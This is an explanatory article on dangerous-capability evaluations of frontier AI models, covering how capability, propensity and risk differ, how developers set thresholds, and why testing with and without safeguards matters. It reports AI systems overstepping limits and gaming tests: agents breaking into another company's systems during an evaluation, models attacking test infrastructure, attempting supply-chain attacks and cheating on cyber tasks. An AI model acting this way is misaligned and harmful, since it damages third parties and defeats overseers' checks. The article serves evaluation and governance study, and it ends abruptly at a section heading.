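# Dangerous-Capability Evaluation: How Testers Measure a Model's Potential for Catastrophic Harm With and Without Safeguards

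## What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially contribute to catastrophic harm, either by helping a person who wants to cause it or by acting on its own. AI developers, government institutes and specialist firms run these tests on the most advanced general-purpose models, usually before release. Developers use the results to decide what protections a model needs and whether to release it. The practice took shape around 2023. It mainly covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that operate or do AI research without human direction. It covers large-scale persuasion less consistently.

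A tester's results depend heavily on how the tester sets up the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to get past a model's refusals. On that evidence, the model will refuse most people who ask for an attack in a chat window.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the same model with its safeguards off. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters, account limits and monitoring that normally stop a model from giving harmful help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI gave the model a computer set up for hacking but no login credentials, and told it to take administrative control of the research section of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defences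 and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had spent five months building the network and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

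Both results are valid, but they answer different questions. Most of the confusion about this kind of testing comes from treating the answer to one question as the answer to another.

### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a model can do when a tester makes a serious effort to get its best performance. Propensity is what the model tends to do. Risk is the likelihood and scale of actual harm, which also depends on factors outside the model, such as who can use it, what skills and materials they already have, and who is trying to stop them.

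In OpenAI's own figures, the more capable attacker had the lower propensity to attack what it shouldn't. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Yet Astra was the stronger attacker on Zero Energy, where it succeeded in every run it finished and Sol failed every run.

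Astra's zero deserves some suspicion, though, because it comes from OpenAI's test of its own model in one simulated setting. A zero in one environment doesn't show what a model will do in another. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra did attempt attacks in testing on the people who maintain open-source software, a route to everyone who relies on their code. Testers also can't infer propensity from capability. AISI counted attempts to cheat on cyber tasks by five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found no clear link between the models' capability and how often they tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

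Estimating risk requires a third set of facts, about who is using the model and what other resources they have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this in terms of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything that actor can use to reach it: money, expertise, materials, staff, and whatever an AI model adds. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but a novice without centrifuges would still be far from building a bomb, so the capability is high and the risk is low. A much smaller amount of help could create considerable risk if it went to a state programme that already has the facilities and lacks one piece of know-how.

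A model can be dangerous even if it has no harmful propensities of its own, because it may obediently do what a malicious user intends.

Zero Energy shows how much more a risk estimate requires than a capability result. The simulated network ran automated protection software but had no security team watching it, and a configuration error let the model reach internal services that AISI had meant to block. AISI also did not measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with their existing tools. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore declined to treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided.

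Risk can also rise without any improvement in the best models, because similar capabilities can spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download, retrain and run without the developer's filters or account checks. The NCSC, relying on AISI's work, estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading models. It expects them to reach cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

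### What counts as catastrophic, and in which domains

Definitions of catastrophic harm usually count deaths or dollars, and their thresholds differ by orders of magnitude. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes harm on the scale of tens of thousands of lives lost, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable disruption of the political order. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger protection, uses thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) has a much lower threshold: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under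 the statute but would fall well below OpenAI's figure. Developers use such definitions to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt.

There is more agreement about where the harm might come from. For chemical and biological weapons, testers measure whether a model can supply expertise that an attacker lacks, for instance by finding the fault in a failed laboratory procedure. The evidence is always indirect because testers can't let anyone build a weapon. Some developers also test for help with nuclear and radiological weapons, where materials and facilities are still harder to get than expertise.

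Tests of cyberattack ability can be the most realistic, because the whole operation takes place on computers. Testers look for the ability to find flaws in software, exploit them, and combine these steps into an intrusion. Still, a score only shows how well a model does the task it was tested on. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of problems about known flaws in the engine that runs code in web browsers. As Socket points out, the benchmark gives the model the flaws, the patches and the debugging tools, so a perfect score does not establish that the model could break into any browser on its own.

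Autonomous operation and AI research are unusual dangers because neither harms anyone directly. Shevlane and colleagues describe the worry about autonomy as a model that breaks out of its environment, earns money, and rents computing power to run further AI systems. AI research is on the list because a model that can build other models may build dangerous ones, or make people who are building them much more productive.

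Persuasion is the least established category of dangerous capability. Shevlane and colleagues included it, and the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), still lists influence and manipulation among the risks from malicious use. But the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) show biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the three tracked categories, with persuasion absent. The step from capability to harm is hard to test, partly because a model can write any amount of propaganda without having an audience that trusts it.

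How much testing a model gets in these domains depends on who built it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers had disclosed about their leading models of late 2025. Five described cyber tests. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described tests of autonomous AI research, and the comparison lists no dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Companies may have run tests they didn't disclose, but outsiders can't check those.

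### Three things "restricted" can mean

People who write about these tests use the word "restricted" for limits on the model, on its working conditions and on the tester.

Safeguards are limits on the model, such as refusals and filters. Testers can evaluate the model in a restricted setting, as ordinary users encounter it, or in an unrestricted setting, with these safeguards removed or switched off. Some tests use an intermediate setting. For example, OpenAI measured some of Astra's skill at writing exploits under Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work, which allows more than the default product.

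Limits on working conditions apply to the tools, network access, time, computing budget and number of attempts a model has during the test, along with any human help and any live defences. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off but did not restrict the model's answers, so a headline that simply calls the model "unrestricted" will mislead.

Evaluator access limits what a tester can do. An outside group may have only the public product, or it may get special versions, internal documents, more time and permission to publish. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) understand how the system fits together. CAISI's experts later found two new security flaws in the released product. When a group without that kind of access finds nothing, the result may reflect its limited access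 more than the model itself.

Below, "restricted" and "unrestricted" refer only to safeguards. Combining the two safeguard settings with two runtime settings gives four basic tests, each suited to a different question. The scaffold in the right-hand column is the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps.

| | Bare runtime: a text prompt and a reply | Fully equipped runtime: tools, a scaffold and a large budget |
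|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards on** | How often does a user get harmful help out of a conversation? | Can a user get an AI agent to carry out a harmful job before the safeguards stop it? |
| **Safeguards off** | What harmful knowledge does the model have, whether or not it would normally share it? | How far towards the harm can the model get at its best? |

Astra's 91.5% refusal rate roughly corresponds to testing with safeguards on and a bare runtime. Its Zero Energy result corresponds to testing with safeguards off and a full set of tools. Both conditions differ between the two tests, so the gap in results can't be attributed to the safeguards alone. To measure the safeguards' effect, a tester has to keep the runtime fixed and change only the safeguards. To measure the effect of tools, the tester has to compare the model with and without tools under the same safeguards.

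Which cell matters most depends on the decision. A company that sells access to a model over the internet, and keeps control of the filters, needs to know how the model behaves with safeguards on. A company that plans to publish the parameters, or fears that someone will steal them, needs the results without safeguards, in the bottom row. Testers often get the results for that row by testing a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing.

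No runtime gives a model every resource it could use, either. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance rose log-linearly with the computing power a model could use during the task. Each doubling of computing power added about the same amount to the score, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. In a separate test, AISI let Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and its performance was still climbing at the limit. Results with safeguards off and good tools are therefore a lower bound on capability. The defences in these tests are also usually weaker than a well-run company's, which is one more reason not to treat the results as a direct measure of risk.

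### How the field began

The first well-known test of this type came before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examined early versions of the model to see whether it could gather resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card (2023) reported that the model was ineffective at these tasks. Evaluator access was already a problem, because the testers did not have the final version and could not retrain the model for the tasks.

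Two months later Shevlane and colleagues, 21 researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits, gave the field its basic vocabulary. They separated evaluations of dangerous capabilities from what they called alignment evaluations, which test propensity. They counted resistance to malicious users as part of alignment, so a refusal rate like Astra's is partly a measure of propensity. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. This deliberately pessimistic assumption lets testers study capability without first settling how likely misuse is, and it is still the main argument for testing with safeguards off.

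Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, applied much of this to Google's Gemini 1.0 models. They tested the models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and the ability to reason about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

These results come from models that are long out of date. In 2023, a developer could offer reassurance by pointing to a model's failures, which is now hard to do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. By September 2026, OpenAI had placed Astra at "Critical", the top level of its framework, for cybersecurity. The case for releasing such a model has to rest on its safeguards and propensities, because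 the developer can no longer argue that it lacks the dangerous capability.

### Who runs the tests in late 2026

Developers do much of the evaluation themselves and publish it in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 ratings of GPT-6.2 Astra, which were Critical in cybersecurity and High, one level down, in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement.

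The main government testers are AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, which both test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. AISI routinely runs simulated networks, and in one exercise it tested seven models in 122 runs. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build the network for Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped review the security design.

Private evaluators tend to specialise. SecureBio concentrates on biology and has supplied or run tests for both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names Apollo Research, alongside AISI, as an outside evaluator of alignment. Irregular works on cyberattacks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from the firm's hardest-to-game suite, which tests models against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. On the suite's easy tier, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6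 Sol to 63% for Astra.

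## Stating the harm, the actor and the threshold

An evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of how a particular actor could use an AI model to cause a particular harm. The question "Does the model help with biological weapons?" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who wants the help or what they can already do. A tester could instead ask whether someone with an undergraduate science degree, who can follow a published laboratory procedure but can't work out why it keeps failing, could get it working with the model's help. This question specifies the actor, their existing abilities, and the step at which the model might make a difference. The tester must also specify the outcome, because the procedure matters only if it is a step towards making a weapon.

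### The remaining distance to harm

CSIS pictures an actor using a ladder to get over a gate. The gate's height represents how hard the harmful outcome is for that actor to reach, not how bad it would be. The actor already has some of the rungs, and the tester has to work out which of the missing ones the model supplies. A capability is dangerous if it "materially weakens a constraint" on a credible route to harm. It is significantly dangerous if it lets more people cause the harm, or lets someone cause it much faster, on a larger scale, more reliably or with less chance of detection.

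CSIS cites a 2026 project in which researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. Such models greatly help a laboratory that already has experts, DNA synthesis and screening equipment, but a novice could do almost nothing with them. CSIS also wants testers to record what human work and physical obstacles remain after the model has helped, and whether the same capability strengthens defenders.

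Developers have to decide which harms deserve a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from AI to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure capabilities that closely track it. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning that the same actor couldn't have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Because of the measurement criterion, a harm that nobody knows how to measure can't get a threshold, however serious it is. OpenAI keeps a separate research list for dangers that don't meet the criteria. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown.

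### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a marginal-risk approach in its guidance on the misuse of dual-use models, which have both beneficial and harmful uses. According to CSIS's summary, this means testers should ask how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. A model that can reproduce a textbook chapter on toxins may do well on a knowledge test but add almost no risk, because an attacker could get the same information from the textbook.

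How much help a model adds depends on which tools count as already available. For help to novices with biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, the baseline in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that Google DeepMind compares its models with a baseline without generative AI.

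These old baselines help testers catch risk that builds up over many releases. If developers compared each new model with whatever was available the month before, each could release a slightly better model and report almost no added risk while the total kept rising. But a model can count as dangerous against a fixed baseline even when withholding it would change little, because attackers can already download something similar. A fixed baseline is also hard to recreate in an experiment, since people who search the web in 2026 will come across AI-written answers.

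Anthropic uses "marginal risk" differently, for the argument that its models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' models pose anyway. If that argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's policy requires approval from the company's board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

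### What the developers' thresholds require

METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, nine of which used capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's wording below comes from version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's labels for its two chemical and biological thresholds.

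| Threshold | Actor | Harm or outcome | Degree of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Creation of a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful" help beyond the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or the model working alone with laboratory equipment | A highly dangerous new threat; for the model alone, a regulated or new one | Enables the expert to develop it, or completes the whole production cycle without people |
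| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Unspecified | Cyberattacks at much greater scale | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | OpenAI's own researchers | Faster AI research | Equivalent to giving each researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | The model | AI research that outpaces human oversight | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
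| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "Significantly" helps |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | New weapons with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19 | Replaces one of the few hundred or so leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit |
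| Anthropic, automated AI research | The model | Dramatically faster AI progress | Replaces all of Anthropic's research staff at up to five times the cost, or plausibly accounts for a doubling in the rate of progress |
| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift level 1, as quoted by METR | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | Any uplift that produces that additional harm |

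Anthropic's CB-1 covers both creating and deploying a threat, while OpenAI's High level for biology, which otherwise seems almost identical, covers only creating one. A model that could help a novice produce a finished agent but not deploy it would cross OpenAI's threshold and arguably not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, so testers can't determine whether a model has reached it from capability tests alone. They also need to estimate how often attackers would try and succeed.

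The AI research thresholds don't involve an attacker. Anthropic's doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one year, and because progress compounds, the gain is much more than twice as large. In the company's example, an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Since July 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. A model could therefore be doing a large share of the research without crossing the threshold.

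Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It identifies the main foreseeable routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm by one of those routes. On a page first published in 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) also announced it was adding "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains from April 2026.

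The three companies also don't set thresholds for the same dangers. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's leaves out. Anthropic's current table of thresholds doesn't include cyberattacks, so a model with Astra's hacking skills would reach OpenAI's top level but cross no cyber threshold at Anthropic.

### Breaking down one threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but no human intervention, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity level "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is that it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

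Each condition contains several claims, and testers can check some of them much more directly than others.

| Claim | What a tester can check directly | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds unknown flaws | Run it on fully updated software and ask the makers whether the flaws are new | Very little |
| It turns them into working exploits | Run the exploits on an isolated copy of the software | Very little |
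| It needs no human intervention | Search the logs for hints and corrections | Whether choosing the target or restarting a stalled run counts |
| The exploits cover all severity levels | Rate each flaw on a standard scale | Whether the model must show every level or only the highest |
| They work in many hardened, critical systems | Count the systems | How many is "many", which systems are critical, and whether a copy represents the live system |
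| The model completes an attack from a high-level goal | Give it a one-sentence goal on a cyber range, a simulated network for trying out attacks | Whether the range's defences resemble those of real targets |
| Its strategy is new | Compare it with recorded attacks | How different a strategy must be |

OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra met the threshold, and its published evidence is strongest on the first two claims. Because the public ExploitBench problems might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built its own version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During the test, Astra found and used two zero-day flaws that weren't part of the exercise. In separate assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened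 operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary account to full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do so in "many" critical systems, because the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system in detail and gives no total. The threshold also requires the model to work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI's summary says Astra can work "without a person guiding each step". These conditions could be quite different, and the announcement doesn't specify how much the experts helped. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests on judgement as well as test results.

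AISI's Zero Energy test is more relevant to the second condition because the model had to take over part of a network. Someone still has to decide whether a network with no security team monitoring it counts as a hardened target, and whether Astra's route through it was new.

### Ruling a capability in or out

A test for ruling a capability out should measure something easier than the threshold that the dangerous task requires, because a model that can't do it can't do the dangerous task either. A test for ruling a capability in has to be at least as hard as the threshold, or be an example of the dangerous task itself. ExploitBench supplies the flaws, so it is useful mainly for ruling out OpenAI's first condition. A model that failed it badly would be unlikely to find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. A perfect score would remove that reassurance, but it wouldn't prove that the model meets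 the condition. A working attack on an up-to-date browser is much closer to proof.

A model crosses OpenAI's threshold if it meets either of the two conditions, so ruling this out requires evidence against both. A model that couldn't write zero-day exploits would fail the first condition but might still meet the second, for example by combining stolen passwords and badly configured services in a way no one had tried.

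Failure is also harder to interpret than success. One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only show that the tester gave it poor tools or too few attempts. If a model fails 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker with that success rate would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 95% of the time.

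For many models, therefore, a developer can show neither that the model has crossed the threshold nor that it hasn't. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI did not decide that Astra had crossed the threshold until 1 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the August finding as preliminary and reports that OpenAI was following the approach it took in 2025 to advanced biology capabilities.

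Anthropic had the same difficulty with AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone. Anthropic had earlier tried to leave a safety margin, a sixfold scaling buffer between its tests and the threshold. It dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise number.

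### Are the thresholds too vague?

Words like "many", "meaningful" and "significantly" leave a lot to the judgment of the developer, which also runs the tests and sells the model. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones. It also notes that the framework has almost nothing on the evaluations that would determine whether a model had crossed them.

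Developers can also change the list of dangers. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for persuasion, but the company removed the category in 2025, saying that it didn't fit the new criteria and that other policies would handle the risk. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. Anthropic has revised its AI research threshold twice and its novel-weapons threshold once since rewriting its policy in February 2026. It published each change, and describes the research threshold as difficult to put into practice. Still, rewriting a threshold as models approach it requires outsiders to place a good deal of trust in the company.

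Developers write their own thresholds under both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. California's law requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU code calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

A threshold can also be loosely linked to the harm behind it. For Critical cyber capability, OpenAI says that exploits "for all software" could lead to catastrophe if someone used them against military or industrial systems, or against OpenAI itself. But the threshold requires exploits in "many" systems, not all. OpenAI's table also doesn't specify who the attacker is, which systems would have to fail, or how their failure would cause harm severe enough to meet OpenAI's own definition, so by CSIS's standard much of the threat model is missing.

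Anthropic gives the fullest defence of loose wording. It argues that tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that a company's most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy tied capability levels to required protections and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and concedes that developers may disagree about what makes an argument good enough. It would prefer to resolve this by having outside bodies judge the arguments.

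That is a good reason not to fix the tests years ahead, but a weaker one for leaving the threshold vague. OpenAI could keep its choice of tests open and still commit, before seeing a model's results, to how many systems count as "many" or how much human help is too much.

In late November 2026, OpenAI called on leading developers to agree on common capability thresholds and to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI suggested tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, possibly alongside other tests. Perplexity would be much easier to compare across companies than "meaningful" help to a novice. But it measures general ability and doesn't specify an actor, a harm or a missing step, so a threshold based on it would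 be even less connected to a threat model than the thresholds developers use now.

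## Choosing which version of the model to test, and who may test it

Once testers have a threat model, they must choose which version of the AI model to run. Developers save several copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Testers can run a checkpoint with or without filters, or train it further so that it stops refusing requests. This choice can greatly change the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and made it better at biology, it beat the human expert score of about 20%.

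Anyone can test a public product, but only the developer of a closed model can supply a version that doesn't refuse. The choice of version therefore also depends on who is testing.

### Four versions and the attackers they represent

| Version | Attacker it represents | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The product as deployed | Someone with an ordinary account, who may try to get past the safeguards | Refusals hide what the model can do, and a new jailbreak may defeat them later |
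| Filters off, trained refusals left in | Someone who has got past the filters but not the refusals, or who uses an open-weight model exactly as published | Testers may mistake refusals for inability |
| A helpful-only model | Someone who has defeated all the safeguards or stolen the parameters | Removing the refusals may have damaged the model's abilities |
| A model the tester has trained to be as dangerous as possible | A well-funded group with technical skill and control of the parameters | A weak training effort gives false reassurance, while a strong one may exceed what most attackers could manage |

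Using the deployed product to measure ability has another drawback besides refusals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on how many requests an account can make may leave testers with too little data for reliable statistics.

A model with its filters switched off may still refuse because of its training, and a careless tester will score those refusals as wrong answers. Meta described some of its cyber tests as running "without guardrails", but Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that the models kept refusing. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without reporting how often they refused. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the test version's refusal rate next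 to its score.

Leftover refusals matter more in some domains than others. OpenAI's o3 refused only 0.7% of the time in the company's cyber tests, so Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary production model there. For biology, they used a helpful-only version.

Developers often have to make a helpful-only model specially, because they may train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, leaving no earlier checkpoint that never refuses. The extra training could make the model worse at biology or programming, and a low score would then reflect that damage. To check for this, testers can compare the helpful-only version with the original on harmless tasks that neither refuses. The published results are fairly reassuring. OpenAI's helpful-only gpt-oss refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general science questions. Bowen and colleagues found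 that helpful-only versions of Meta's Llama 3 models refused much less but did just as well on multiple-choice chemistry questions.

A helpful-only model has no extra training in weapons or hacking. An attacker who controls the parameters could add that training, so a tester who is worried about that attacker has to do the same.

Any of these versions may also differ from the model that the developer releases. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had completed Zero Energy in a little over five hours. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber help, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Tighter safeguards matter for what ordinary users can do with the product, but they wouldn't change AISI's result, because AISI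 was measuring what the model could do without safeguards.

It is a bigger problem if the developer keeps training the model itself. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change substantially during the 20 working days that an outside evaluation may take. Testing earlier gives evaluators more time but makes it less likely that the model they test matches the final version. Repeating a few of the tests on the final version would help.

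### The case for testing with and without safeguards

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI argued that developers should report results for both a pre-mitigation and a post-mitigation model. They define a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety measures, which refuses nothing and is at least about as capable as the released model on uncontroversial tasks. A post-mitigation model has gone through safety training or has filters around it, and is usually the one the public uses. A model with its filters off but its trained refusals intact is therefore still post-mitigation.

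Testing both versions gives four possible combinations, and each supports a different decision about release.

| | The released version reliably refuses dangerous requests | The released version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capabilities without safeguards** | Probably safe to offer online, and to publish the parameters | May still be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before building a more capable model |
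| **Dangerous capabilities without safeguards** | May be safe to offer online with restrictions. The developer should not publish the parameters, must protect them from theft, and needs very reliable safeguards before letting customers retrain the model | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards are stronger |

A refusal rate alone can't show how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. A model that refuses every dangerous request might lack dangerous capabilities, or it might enable catastrophic harm once someone obtains its parameters and removes the safeguards.

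One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model can't do anything dangerous, it may not matter how often it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that its refusal rate still shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a more dangerous successor. This is a good reason to run the test, but not much of a reason to delay the current model's release. The objection matters less for a model like Astra, whose release already depends on its safeguards, because OpenAI has to know how capable the model is to judge how well the safeguards need to work.

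The grid treats refusal as all or nothing, which is a weakness. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and failed to refuse about one in twelve, and the grid doesn't specify whether that counts as reliable. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is mainly about misuse. It is much less useful for a model that might deceive its developers or pursue harmful aims of its own.

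They tried the method on four models. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models almost never refuse. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, more like those a would-be weapon-maker might send. They kept the 39 that an automated classifier rated unsafe and used a separate automated grader to judge the answers.

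| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests | What the results would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Online access with restrictions |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | No release until its safeguards improve |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Possibly even publishing the parameters |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Possibly even publishing the parameters |

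In the last column, accuracy above 60% counts as dangerous and compliance above 20% counts as weak refusal. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the work, calls these limits arbitrary. If the accuracy limit were 80%, none of the four models would count as dangerous, and GPT-4o's high compliance would only be a warning about future models. The compliance figures are also rough because they come from only 39 requests. A model that complied with 5 of them (13%) could have a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The exercise is a useful demonstration of the grid, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o was too dangerous to release.

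Bowen and colleagues also surveyed what developers had published by early 2025. Only OpenAI's system card for o1 gave detailed results for both versions. Anthropic had published results only for its low-refusal models. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on, even though customers could retrain the model. Meta had published only one sentence about its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1, reporting no "meaningful uplift" without specifying which version it had tested. Alibaba had published a brief check of refusals, and DeepSeek had published no safety tests for its V3 model. Outside evaluators, including METR and AISI, had mostly tested post-mitigation models.

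That survey is now out of date. By the end of 2026, AISI had tested two of OpenAI's leading models without safeguards, and results with and without safeguards were public for Astra. But the Astra results come from different tasks, so they don't provide the like-for-like comparison that Bowen and colleagues wanted.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

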